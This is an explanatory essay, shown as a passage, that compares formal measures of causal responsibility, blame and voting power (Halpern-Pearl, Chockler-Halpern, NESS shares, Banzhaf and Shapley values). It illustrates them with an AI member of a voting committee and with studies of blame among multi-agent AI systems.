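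In one contingency, the second shareholder votes no and the fourth votes yes. Condition (a) of the 2004 conditions holds because without the third shareholder the motion has 35 + 15 = 50 votes and fails. Condition (b) holds because with the third shareholder the motion has 65 votes and passes. The first and fifth shareholders keep their actual votes, so restoring those votes changes nothing. Changing only one other shareholder's vote is not enough, so k = 2 and the third shareholder's degree of responsibility is 1/3.

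In the 2005 version, by Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, the result must also survive when only some of the changes in the contingency happen:

(b, 2005) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w′, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

If the second shareholder switches to no while the fourth stays at no, the motion has 35 + 15 = 50 votes and fails even though the third shareholder votes yes, so this contingency is not allowed. Using the fifth shareholder instead of the fourth gives the same total. The contingency with three changes is not allowed either, because if only the first shareholder switches, 20 + 15 = 35 votes remain. No other contingency makes the third shareholder's vote critical, so that vote is not a cause and its degree of responsibility is 0.

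Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the definition again. One may no longer give other variables hypothetical values, only hold them at their actual ones:

(a, 2015) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where w stands for the actual values of W.

If the other shareholders vote as they did, the motion passes with 55 votes even without the third, so again the third vote is not a cause. The 2015 version also allows several votes to be a cause jointly, but the third vote is not part of any joint cause. A group of shareholders can defeat the motion by switching only if it includes the first or the second, and either of these could have defeated it alone. AC3 excludes the third vote because a cause cannot include unnecessary votes.

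| Version | What a contingency may do | Third shareholder's degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2001, as printed in 2004 | Change other votes, if the result survives all the changes together | 1/3 |
| 2005 | Change other votes, if the result also survives any selection of the changes | 0 |
| 2015 | Hold other variables at their actual values | 0 |

An example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl prompted the 2005 change. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C does. Under the 2001 conditions, A's loading B's gun is a cause of the death, because it would have been critical if B had shot and C had not. Few people would accept this, and *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) describes the original limits on contingencies as "too liberal". The 2005 version requires that the prisoner still die if only C's shooting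 is changed. He would survive, because B did not shoot, so A's loading the gun is not a cause.

The third shareholder's case is similar, because that vote would have mattered only if an opponent had changed sides. At 5–2 in the seven-seat committee, a yes voter has degree 1/2 because that vote can make up for the loss of another supporter. The third shareholder's vote cannot make up for the loss of the first, and if the second drops out, the motion falls one vote short. Zero is therefore the more sensible answer, although with a quota of 50 instead of 51, the third could replace the second and would have degree 1/2. Halpern's 2014 restatement of the formula uses the 2005 condition, so 1/3 is best treated as a product of the older text.

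The calculation for the committee changes slightly under the 2015 version. At 5–2, no single yes vote is a cause, but any two together are a cause. Halpern treats being part of a joint cause as equivalent to being a cause in the earlier versions. If k is the number of other votes in the smallest joint cause, the degrees are still 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

The versions also differ when all votes have equal weight. Halpern discusses an example by Jonathan Livengood in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17–2. With only two candidates, none of the versions makes B's voters a cause of A's victory. Now suppose there is a third candidate, C, who gets no votes. If eight of A's voters had chosen C instead, A would lead C by 9–8, and a single B voter could force a tie by also switching to C. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, but not the 2015 version, this possibility makes each B voter a cause of A's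 victory, with degree of responsibility 1/9. Under those two earlier versions, an AI director who backed the losing bidder for a contract would likewise bear some responsibility for the winning bid, merely because a third bidder was on the list.

### When the choice of variables matters

Even with the definition settled, the answer depends on the model. In the standard example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later.

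The simplest model has three variables: Suzy throws (ST), Billy throws (BT) and the bottle shatters (BS), with BS = ST ∨ BT, so that either throw is enough. Suzy and Billy are interchangeable in this model. Each throw becomes critical if the other person does not throw, so each is a cause with degree of responsibility 1/2. This would be right if the rocks had hit at the same time.

To represent what really happened, Halpern and Pearl add two variables, Suzy's rock hits (SH) and Billy's rock hits (BH):

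SH = ST  
BH = BT ∧ ¬SH  
BS = SH ∨ BH

Billy's throw could matter only if Suzy had not thrown. But AC2(b) also requires the bottle to shatter in that contingency when BH has its actual value, 0. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy doesn't hit, the bottle survives, so Billy's throw is not a cause. Suzy's throw is a cause. Her degree of responsibility can be 1 because, with BH held at 0, the bottle shatters exactly when she throws, and no other variable has to change from its actual value.

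That calculation relies on a setting in which Suzy does not throw and Billy throws but misses, even though his aim is perfect. Chockler and Halpern allow the modeller to exclude such settings as unreasonable. Suzy's throw is then critical only if Billy does not throw, so her degree of responsibility is 1/2. Their paper gives both figures.

A committee can have the same structure. Suppose the clerk calls the seven members in order and stops counting after the fourth yes, and all seven say yes. If the model has a variable for whether each vote is counted, the last three members are in Billy's position and have degree 0. The first four are in Suzy's position and have degree 1, or 1/4 if the modeller rules out a clerk who ignores votes that are still needed. An AI that votes last would therefore have no responsibility for a motion it supported, though its degree would be 1/4 if the same 7–0 result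 came from a show of hands.

A voter's degree of responsibility also depends on how many people each variable represents. Chockler and Halpern point out that if a single variable stands for ten of the voters in the 11–0 election, the remaining voter's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2, because one change to that variable can switch five votes. Likewise, if one variable stands for all six humans on the committee, the AI's degree at 7–0 rises from 1/4 to 1/2.

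They suggest correcting this with weights. The degree of responsibility is then the weight of the vote being judged, divided by the sum of that weight and the weight of the variables in W, with W chosen to be as light as possible. If the AI's vote has weight 1 and the humans' variable has weight 3, the AI's degree is again 1/4. But at 6–1 with the AI in favour, the humans' variable needs a weight of 2 to give the correct degree of 1/3. Since no fixed weight works for both results, it is safer to give each person a separate variable.

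Using a single variable for the six humans' votes is justified if one shareholder instructs all six and they always vote together. The variable then has only two values, six yes votes or none. The motion passes with six and fails with none, whatever the AI does, so the AI's degree of responsibility is 0. The minutes would show 7–0 in every case.

Some modellers also exclude contingencies that are too unusual. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a drink that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the antidote is a cause of survival because it would have been critical if someone had added poison. The equations for this example have the same form as those of the simple rock-throwing model, so they alone cannot explain why people accept a cause in one case and reject it in the other. Halpern describes a remedy he developed with the philosopher Christopher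 Hitchcock. They rank situations by how normal they are and ignore any contingency that leads to a less normal situation than the real one.

The remedy works badly for a board that nearly always agrees. To give SKAI a degree of 1/4 for a unanimous vote, we have to imagine three other directors voting against the motion. If three such votes are less normal on this board than unanimity, that contingency is excluded, and again nobody counts as a cause of the decision. Halpern acknowledges that a modeller could rule out any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking of what is normal.

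Halpern and Pearl regard dependence on the model as a feature, because people who disagree about causes can then argue about which model describes the world better. This is a reasonable defence when evidence can settle the argument. For example, emails or meeting papers could show whether directors read SKAI's conclusions before voting. The defence is weaker for choices that no document can settle, such as which contingencies are too strange to consider. The modeller also decides what to leave in the background, and nothing in the background can be a cause. If a model of the board has no variable for the AI's briefing, the modeller cannot calculate the briefing's degree of responsibility, however much it influenced the directors.

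### Only the shortest route counts

Because k is the smallest number of changes that makes a vote critical, the formula does not reflect how many different sets of changes would do so. Under the rule [8; 3, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], a unanimous yes vote gives 11 votes, three more than the motion needs, so no member is critical. A three-vote member becomes critical if any one of the other six members switches to no. A one-vote member becomes critical after a single switch only if one of the two three-vote members makes it. Both have k = 1 and therefore the same degree of responsibility, 1/2.

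This is a serious omission if the measure is supposed to show how easily a vote could have decided the result. It matters less for checking how well a system tolerates faults, one of the uses Chockler and Halpern had in mind. If a component's degree is 1/3, the system can survive any two simultaneous failures, and to know this an engineer needs the smallest number of failures that would bring the system down. For a committee, the equivalent number is the fewest colleagues who would have had to vote differently before the AI's vote mattered, but it doesn't show how likely they were to do so.

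The formula also does not account for the size of a contribution once that contribution is critical. The shareholders with 35 and 20 votes both had degree 1. In a similar case from Chockler and Halpern, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. They give each person a degree of 1/2, but this appears to be a slip. Either person could have saved the porch by staying away, so by their own definition both have degree 1. Their weighted formula also gives both people 1, since no other variable has to change. It gives them different degrees only when either load alone would collapse the porch. If the porch could bear just 99 pounds, the weighted degrees would be 0.9 and 0.1.

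Chockler and Halpern say that a definition like theirs cannot be right or wrong, only more or less useful, and that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. They deliberately leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives open to them, which they consider necessary for moral judgement. The later survey *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) goes further and claims, based on experiments, that the measure qualitatively matches how people assign responsibility.

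They also recognised that responsibility for a critical vote can feel more or less diffuse. A voter who decides an election 1–0 and one of the hundred who win it 100–99 both have degree 1, yet the second can fairly say that 99 others voted the same way. Halpern was working with the economist Itzhak Gilboa on a definition that would separate such cases. It was based on the Shapley value, a method of dividing a joint gain that is also the basis of the Shapley-Shubik index.

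## Can responsibility for a vote be divided into shares?

Chockler-Halpern degrees of responsibility need not sum to 1. In the seven-seat committee they sum to 1.75 after a 7–0 vote and to 4 after a 4–3 vote, so an AI with a degree of 1/4 does not bear a quarter of the responsibility. Dividing responsibility into shares, for instance to split a fine, requires a measure whose values sum to 1. The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices have this property, and several authors have adapted them to votes that have already taken place.

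### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

In *Degrees of Causation*, the philosophers Braham and van Hees (2009) start from the NESS test, which many legal scholars accept. An action passes the test if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The idea goes back to John Stuart Mill, and the lawyers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré stated it in 1959.

Suppose three walkers find a jogger trapped under a tree trunk. Two people are enough to lift it, but all three do. No single walker's help was necessary, so by the but-for test nobody caused the rescue. By the NESS test all three did, because any two of them were enough to lift the trunk and neither of the two could have lifted it alone.

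A set of yes votes in a committee is sufficient if it passes the motion however the other members vote. After a 7–0 vote, the AI's vote and any three others form such a set. There are 20 of these sets, and the AI's vote is necessary to each.

Every vote in the set must actually have been cast, which makes the test stricter than Halpern and Pearl's 2001 definition. In the company whose five shareholders have 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 votes, with a quota of 51, the first three passed a motion against the other two. The third vote was not a cause, because it isn't necessary to any sufficient set of the three yes votes. Halpern and Pearl's later definitions give the same result. Braham and van Hees use the same example, but they think the third shareholder may still deserve blame, since only luck kept that vote from being a cause.

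### Counting the sets

An action either passes the NESS test or fails it. Braham and van Hees get degrees by counting how many times it passes:

share of member i = (sufficient sets of actual votes in which i's vote was critical) ÷ (the same count summed over all members)

If each member has one vote, the yes voters get equal shares, 1/4 each after a 4–3 vote and 1/7 each after a 7–0 vote. After a unanimous yes vote, the shares equal the Banzhaf index, because every winning coalition then consists of members who voted yes. For example, if the AI has a veto and the motion passes 7–0, its share is 0.412.

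When members are unequal, the choice of which sets to count affects their shares. Braham and van Hees describe a five-member committee that adopts a proposal if member 1 votes for it, or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote for it. The usual form of the NESS test counts only minimal sets, those with no unnecessary votes. The five minimal sets are member 1 alone and the four possible trios of the others. Member 1 belongs to one minimal set and each of the others belongs to three, so member 1's share is 1/13 and everyone else's is 3/13, even though only member 1 could have adopted the proposal alone.

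Braham and van Hees therefore also count sets that contain unnecessary votes, as long as the vote being judged is critical. Member 1 is critical in 11 sets: alone (1 set), with any one of the others (4 sets), and with any two (6 sets). Each of the others is still critical in only three trios. The shares become 11/23 for member 1 and 3/23 for each of the others, which is much more plausible.

The economist Manfred Holler had based his power index, the Public Good Index, only on minimal winning coalitions. He argues that larger coalitions form through luck or shared preferences, so they should not count towards a member's power. Oddly, the index can give a larger share to a member with fewer votes. If all five shareholders in the company above vote yes, the one with 20 votes gets 2/15 and each of those with 15 votes gets 3/15. Braham and van Hees's index gives them 5/25 and 3/25 respectively.

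Holler (2011), in *Pathology or Revelation?*, answers the five-member example by considering the opposite outcome. Suppose the proposal is to pollute a lake. Keeping the lake clean takes member 1 and any two of the others. Counting the minimal sets for that outcome, member 1 gets 1/3 and the others get 1/6 each. Holler suggests treating a strange ranking as a warning about the decision rule, which here lets two separate groups adopt the proposal, since member 1 can do it alone and so can any three of the others. The warning is useful, but it doesn't make the index a good measure of responsibility. If the lake is already polluted, people will want to know who polluted it, and the index still gives member 1 only 1/13 for that outcome.

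### One action or several?

Braham and van Hees add a refinement for agents who do more than one thing. Suppose three firms each dump a different toxin into a river, and any one of the toxins would kill all the fish, so each firm's share is 1/3. Then the first firm takes over the third and dumps both toxins itself. The river receives the same toxins as before, but counting firms would now give the two remaining firms 1/2 each. Braham and van Hees instead count toxins and add up each firm's shares, which gives the first firm 2/3.

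The same problem would arise if one AI system filled two of the committee's seven seats. After a 7–0 vote, the AI's share is 1/3 if its two votes count as a single action, and 2/7 if they count separately, which is the figure the refined index gives.

When people contribute different amounts of the same thing, Braham and van Hees divide the amounts into equal units and treat each unit as an action. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, a porch collapses under 900 pounds of one person's garbage and 100 pounds of another's. Both people have a degree of responsibility of 1 under Chockler and Halpern's measure, but Braham and van Hees's method gives them shares of 0.9 and 0.1.

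The answer is less clear for weighted votes, because it depends on what counts as one action. When the shareholders with 35 and 20 votes pass a motion by themselves, each gets 1/2 if casting a block of votes is one action. If every vote is a separate action, they get 35/55 and 20/55, which are proportional to their weights. Braham and van Hees treat the block as one action in their voting example, and they assume that each case has exactly one appropriate division into actions. The formula doesn't determine that division, but I think theirs is right for votes because a shareholder normally casts the whole block together.

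### An amount or a share?

In *A Note on Measuring Voters' Responsibility* (2008), a reply to a draft of the article, Felsenthal and Machover accept the NESS test but object to dividing responsibility into shares. If all three members of a group vote yes, each has a share of 1/3 under both majority rule and unanimity, even though a single member could have stopped the motion only under unanimity. They conclude that responsibility is primarily an absolute amount, and that shares can be calculated from the amounts afterwards.

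They measure the amount with Coleman's power to prevent action, restricted to the members who voted yes:

responsibility of yes voter i = (winning coalitions of yes voters in which i is critical) ÷ (all winning coalitions of yes voters)

With three yes votes under majority rule, the winning coalitions are the three pairs and the full trio. Each member is critical in two of these four, so each has responsibility 1/2. Under unanimity, the only winning coalition is the full trio, so each member has responsibility 1.

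Felsenthal and Machover leave out the no voters because including them can give a critical voter less responsibility than a voter who was not critical. In their six-member example, including the no voters would give 9/17 to a member whose vote was not critical and 5/17 to each of two members whose votes were. Counting only yes voters gives the first member 0 and the other two 1 each.

Suppose the seven-seat committee passes the motion 5–2 with the AI in favour. The five yes voters form six winning coalitions: five sets of four, and all five together. The AI is critical in the four sets of four that include it, so its responsibility is 4/6.

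| Result | Chockler-Halpern degree | Felsenthal and Machover's measure | Sum of their measure over yes voters | Braham and van Hees's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | 1 | 1/1 = 1 | 4 | 0.250 |
| 5–2 | 0.5 | 4/6 = 0.667 | 3.333 | 0.200 |
| 6–1 | 0.333 | 10/22 = 0.455 | 2.727 | 0.167 |
| 7–0 | 0.25 | 20/64 = 0.3125 | 2.1875 | 0.143 |

The shares in the last column understate the difference between the cases. An AI whose vote decided the motion gets a quarter, and an AI that joined a unanimous committee gets a seventh, although only the first could have stopped the motion. The absolute measures show this difference clearly. A weakness of both the absolute measures and the shares is that a director who has decided to vote for a bad motion can lower their own figure by persuading colleagues to vote for it too.

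Felsenthal and Machover's measure also treats every coalition of yes voters as equally likely, for the same reason the standard power indices do. They offer it as a benchmark for cases where only the voting rule and the votes are known.

### The takeover paradox

A member's share can also fall when it casts more votes for the motion. Under the rule [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], a unanimous yes vote gives the six-vote member a share of 11/23, or 0.478. Felsenthal and Machover then let this member buy one of the single votes, so the rule becomes [11; 7, 5, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1]. After another unanimous yes vote, the buyer's share is 17/36, or 0.472, so it seems to have contributed less despite casting one more vote.

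The buyer has a veto before and after the purchase, so its responsibility is 1 both times. The five-vote member's responsibility falls from 31/33 to 15/17, but that of each remaining one-vote member rises from 1/33 to 1/17. Together, the four remaining one-vote members gain more than the five-vote member and the seller lose, so the total grows and the buyer's share of it falls.

Felsenthal and Machover also apply the paradox to pollution, saying that the worst polluter would pay a smaller fine if it took over a smaller polluter and dumped both firms' toxins. This doesn't happen under the refined index, which splits toxin into equal units, so the firm's share would rise from 6/16 to 7/16. The voting version also disappears if the purchased vote still counts as a separate action, since the buyer's share is then 33/69 + 1/69 = 34/69, or 0.493. The paradox therefore depends on treating the buyer's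 seven votes as one action, and shareholders do usually cast their votes as a block.

### Shapley values for blame

Braham and van Hees also considered an index based on the Shapley value and rejected it. Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a joint gain satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the total.
- Symmetry: members who contribute equally get equal shares.
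- Null player: a member who contributes nothing gets nothing.
- Additivity: a member's share in two games combined is the sum of the shares in each.

They object to additivity. Combining two situations can produce an entirely different structure of causes, so there is no reason why shares in the combined situation should be the sums of the shares in the original two.

The choice matters a lot in the five-member example. Member 1 is pivotal whenever it comes first, second or third in an ordering, so its share under the Shapley-Shubik index is 3/5.

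| How the shares are calculated | Member 1 | Each other member |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal sets (Holler) | 0.077 | 0.231 |
| Minimal sets for the opposite outcome (Holler) | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| All sets with a critical vote (Braham and van Hees) | 0.478 | 0.130 |
| Orderings (Shapley-Shubik) | 0.600 | 0.100 |

The Chockler-Halpern degree is 1/3 for all five members, because each vote becomes critical after two changes. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) argues for the Shapley value because it counts every set of changes that would make an action critical, not only the smallest. Braham and van Hees's index does too, so this argument supports counting more sets but does not favour Shapley's way of weighting them.

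Computer scientists now often use Shapley values to divide credit or blame among AI agents that work together. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, combine Shapley values with the NESS test. In their example, two self-driving vehicles approach an icy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Had they braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. They would therefore still have crashed with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, leaving 0.88 of the responsibility to divide between them.

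To find the first vehicle's share, Mu and Najib calculate how much its failure to brake raises the chance of a crash. The chance rises from 0.12 to 0.6 if the second vehicle tries to stop, and from 0.2 to 1 if it does not. The average of the two increases, 0.48 and 0.8, is 0.64. The same calculation gives the second vehicle 0.24. The first vehicle bears more responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping.

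Mu and Najib defend the division on the grounds that it is efficient and symmetric and gives null players nothing. They set aside the standard form of additivity because they do not find it useful for their purpose. But without additivity, the other three conditions do not single out the Shapley value, since the Banzhaf index also satisfies them. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on database queries, likewise argues that Shapley's conditions do not establish a single valid measure of responsibility.

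They also claim that an agent's responsibility cannot fall when one replaces an outcome with a broader, avoidable one. A seven-member committee that unanimously votes yes is a counterexample. For the outcome "the AI votes yes", their formula gives the AI a responsibility of 1. For the broader outcome "at least one member votes yes", it gives the AI 1/7, because any of the seven votes would have been enough.

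In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) use Shapley values to explain disasters in simulations, such as a market crash among agents that run on language models. They divide the risk among individual actions and then add up each agent's part. They too chose the Shapley value because it satisfies the four conditions. To test what an action contributed, they replace it with a safe one chosen by experts and replay the simulation. They found that a few agents usually drove these events.

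An agent's share of the credit depends on what one puts in its place. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compared several options in teams of language-model agents. When they removed agents altogether, most of the credit went to a few indispensable ones, such as the agent that assigns the work. When they kept each role but gave it to a different model, the credit was spread more evenly. They also asked a language model to predict how a team would have done without a given agent, and on one benchmark its predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases.

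The natural replacement for an AI director could be a no vote or a human director. If a human in the same seat would also have voted yes, replacing the AI would not change the result, and the AI's share is 0 even after a 4–3 vote. A company that blames its AI for a decision should therefore say what it is comparing the AI with.

Lu and colleagues found that removing one agent at a time identified the key agents as well as Shapley values did, with between a half and a twelfth of the computation. This method is the but-for test, which gives every member of a unanimous committee a responsibility of 0. It works well for finding the agent on which a team depends, but it divides responsibility poorly when several members would each have been enough to produce the outcome.

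Researchers agree less about how to divide responsibility for failures. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses Shapley values. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) use Shapley values only when a team succeeds. A failed task scores 0 in their framework, which leaves no reward to divide, so they look for the first error instead. Their proposal is theoretical and untested. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, found that blame based on Shapley values does not always give agents an incentive to perform well, and that using the Banzhaf index can assign them too much blame.

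### When someone has to pay

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that dividing a joint result into shares can lead people to act badly. In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them. You could be one of the four or go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you leave, a fifth person will take your place on the platform, so everyone will live, whereas the ten will die if you stay. But if each of the four is credited with an equal share of the hundred lives, you save 25 people by staying and only ten by leaving, which wrongly implies that you should stay.

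Parfit's objection rules out using shares to choose what to do. It also applies to a director about to cast the fourth yes vote for a bad investment. Voting no would prevent the whole loss, so the director should not act as if only a quarter of it were at stake. Dividing the bill afterwards is a different problem. Braham and van Hees allow that someone with a partial share of the causation may be fully responsible.

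Felsenthal and Machover accept that a share is necessary when an authority wants to divide a fixed reward or penalty in proportion to each member's contribution. Suppose a motion passes 4–3, with the AI among the four in favor, and a regulator fines those four a total of $12 million. If the AI counts as a member, each of the three human directors pays $3 million and someone has to pay the AI's $3 million. If it doesn't, each director pays $4 million. The directors would therefore save money by insisting that the AI is a full member. Their absolute responsibility is 1 either way, so a regulator could avoid this incentive by setting a separate penalty for each director.

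Courts often need shares as well, but a share does not always limit what someone must pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, illustrates two rules with a victim who suffers $100,000 in damage. Under comparative negligence, a victim who was 10% at fault can recover at most $90,000. In the second case, the victim was not at fault, the company that deployed an AI was 20% at fault, and the user was 80% at fault but has no money. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full $100,000 from the company.

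Another option is not to divide liability. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points to company law as a model for groups of AI agents, since it can hold a firm liable as a single legal entity instead of its individual employees. If a company had to pay for all the harm its board caused, the victim would not need to know the AI's share. The company might still want to know it, for example if its contract with the AI's supplier let it recover part of the loss.

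## When do voting power and responsibility give different answers?

Voting power depends only on the voting rule, while responsibility depends on the votes cast, so a company that wants one figure for its AI director will find several. The table compares the measures for an AI that votes yes in the seven-seat committee. "Absolute responsibility" is the measure that Felsenthal and Machover take from Coleman's power to prevent action, and "share" is the one Braham and van Hees get by counting sufficient sets.

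| Result when the AI votes yes | Combinations of the other six votes | Penrose-Banzhaf measure | Degree of responsibility | Absolute responsibility | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 4–3 | 20 | 0.3125 | 1 | 1 | 0.250 |
| Passes 5–2 | 15 | 0.3125 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.200 |
| Passes 6–1 | 6 | 0.3125 | 0.333 | 0.455 | 0.167 |
| Passes 7–0 | 1 | 0.3125 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | 0.143 |
| Fails | 22 | 0.3125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

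When a motion passes, the two measures differ most at 4–3, because voting power is calculated without knowing that the humans will split 3–3. The AI's degree of responsibility falls as the majority grows, and at 7–0 it is lower than its voting power.

At 7–0, the absolute measure equals the Penrose-Banzhaf measure for the same reason that the share equals the Banzhaf index after a unanimous yes vote. Equality with the Penrose-Banzhaf measure also requires a voting rule under which motions pass half the time.

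### Cases of disagreement

Suppose the AI votes no and the motion passes 4–3. The AI's voting power is still 0.3125, but its degree of responsibility for the result is 0, since a no vote cannot help a motion to pass. If every member votes by coin toss, the AI loses in 44 of the 128 voting patterns, or about a third of the time. The zero applies only to the AI's vote, and an AI that voted against a bad investment may still have supplied the forecast that persuaded the other members.

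A member with little voting power can still be fully responsible for a result. Under the rule [11; 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1], suppose an AI has one vote and everyone except the five-vote member votes yes. The motion gets exactly 11 votes, so the AI's degree of responsibility is 1, although its voting power is only 1/64. The five-vote member has a voting power of 31/64 but no responsibility for the result.

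Degrees of responsibility are less reasonable after a landslide under the same rule. If all seven members vote yes, the one-vote AI has a degree of 1/2, because its vote becomes critical as soon as the five-vote member switches to no. An AI in the committee with equal votes has 20 times as much voting power, but its degree after a unanimous vote is only 1/4. The five-vote member's degree is also 1/2, because the formula counts only the fewest vote changes needed to make a member's vote critical. Felsenthal and Machover's measure gives 31/33 for the five-vote member and 1/33 for the one-vote AI.

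If the AI in the seven-seat committee has a veto and approves every motion, its voting power is still 42/64. Its degree of responsibility is 1 when a motion passes and 0 when a motion fails despite its yes vote. Such an AI looks like a rubber stamp in the minutes, and it may well be one, since a degree of 1 does not show that it examined the motion.

A unanimity rule produces the widest gap for an ordinary seat. In a group of seven, each member has a voting power of 1/64 but a degree of responsibility of 1 whenever a motion passes.

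### When the measures agree

A member who can decide every vote alone has a voting power of 1 and a degree of responsibility of 1 for every result. A member whose vote can never matter, like Luxembourg in the early Council of Ministers, has 0 for both.

The measures also agree, more loosely, about members on the winning side of a weighted vote, where a member with more votes never has a lower degree of responsibility than one with fewer. If a contingency makes the smaller member's vote critical while the larger member still votes with the winners, the larger member's vote is critical too. If the larger member switches sides in that contingency, the smaller one can switch instead, and the larger one's vote becomes critical after the same number of changes. The two degrees can be equal, as they were after the unanimous vote, but the order can reverse only if the members voted on opposite sides.

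### Averaging responsibility: the degree of blame

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is an average over the 64 combinations of the other members' votes, counting 1 when the AI's vote is critical and 0 when it is not. Basteck and Lojkine describe the same calculation as the average number of results that a member can bring about, minus one. The AI can bring about two results when its vote is critical and one when it is not, so its average is 1.3125 and its measure is 0.3125.

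One can average degrees of responsibility in the same way, and Chockler and Halpern already had a name for the result. Their degree of blame is the degree of responsibility that an agent should expect its action to have, given what it knew beforehand:

degree of blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in situation s) × Pr(s)

The sum runs over every situation s that the agent considered possible, and Pr(s) is the probability the agent gave it. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but nobody knows which rifle has the live bullets. All ten shoot, and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullets had been certain that his rifle held blanks, his degree of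 blame would be 0 even though he killed the prisoner.

For an AI that votes yes in the seven-seat committee, suppose it knows only the rule and treats each colleague's vote as a coin toss. The table at the start of the section gives everything needed:

(20 × 1 + 15 × 1/2 + 6 × 1/3 + 1 × 1/4 + 22 × 0) ÷ 64 = 29.75/64 = 0.465

Chockler and Halpern do not work out this case, so the figure is a new calculation from their definition. It is higher than the AI's voting power because it also gives some weight to the 22 combinations in which the motion passes with votes to spare. These add 9.75/64, or 0.152, to the 0.3125 that comes from critical votes.

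Blame and voting power are equal when there are no such near-critical votes. The firing squad is one example, since each shot either killed the prisoner or did nothing, and a marksman's blame is his chance of having the live bullets. The two are also equal for an AI with a veto that votes yes. Its vote is critical whenever the motion passes, so its degree of blame is 42/64, the same as its voting power. If it votes no, its degree of blame for the motion's failure is higher, 51.75/64 or 0.809, because it may have been one of several members whose no votes would have been enough.

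The order of voting can also remove the difference. Chockler and Halpern assign no responsibility to an action in situations where the outcome has already happened. If a clerk calls the members one by one, declares the motion passed at the fourth yes, and calls the AI last, then the AI's yes vote can contribute only when the humans have split 3–3. Its degree of blame falls from 0.465 to 0.3125, which equals its voting power.

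Blame also depends on what the agent believes about the others. Under Philip Straffin's second assumption, all members share one randomly drawn probability of voting yes, and the average of critical votes becomes the Shapley-Shubik index. Every number of yes votes among the six humans, from zero to six, is then equally likely, so the degree of blame becomes (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ÷ 7 = 0.298.

| How the six humans vote | Chance that the AI's vote is critical | Degree of blame for a yes vote |
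|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a coin | 0.313 | 0.465 |
| All share one random probability of voting yes | 0.143 | 0.298 |
| Each independently votes yes 90% of the time | 0.015 | 0.315 |

On a board that approves nearly everything, the AI's vote is hardly ever critical, yet its expected responsibility is still about two thirds of the coin-toss figure. A director on such a board who says "my vote would have made no difference" is nearly always right, but their degree of blame is still above zero.

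Chockler and Halpern allow blame to be measured by the beliefs an agent should have held. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The degree of blame is 0 under the doctor's own beliefs, but a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked. The same argument applies to a director who could have asked colleagues how they meant to vote. The director's degree of blame is 1 if the other six would have been split 3–3, and 1/4 if all six would have said yes. For an AI, it is unclear whose beliefs to use, because the system may not have stable expectations about its colleagues, and the company that installed it could have studied the minutes.

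### A measure that gives credit for large majorities

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh thinks voting power itself should include near-critical votes. In *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, he compares a one-sided vote to two assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment. Neither made the difference, since the other's bullet would have killed the victim anyway, but both helped cause the death. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure counts only votes that made the difference, so it treats a vote won by a large majority as if nobody had exercised any power.

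Some philosophers reply that in such cases the group causes the outcome and no individual does. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, answer with an argument from the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, who finds it implausible that a group could cause something if none of its members played a causal role. Abizadeh and the mathematician Adrian Vetta therefore give each member an efficacy score for every possible voting pattern:

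- The score is 1 if the member's vote is critical.
- It is 0 if the member is on the losing side.
- Otherwise, it is the average of the member's scores in all the patterns that have one fewer vote on the winning side and still produce the same result.

The third rule refers back to the same scores, which is why they call it the Recursive Measure. A member's voting power is then the expected score:

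Recursive Measure of member i = Σ αᵢ(S) × P(S)

Here αᵢ(S) is member i's efficacy score in voting pattern S, and P(S) is the probability of that pattern. When three members pass a motion 3–0 by majority rule, removing one yes vote leaves one of three possible 2–1 results. Each member is critical in two of these, so each scores 2/3.

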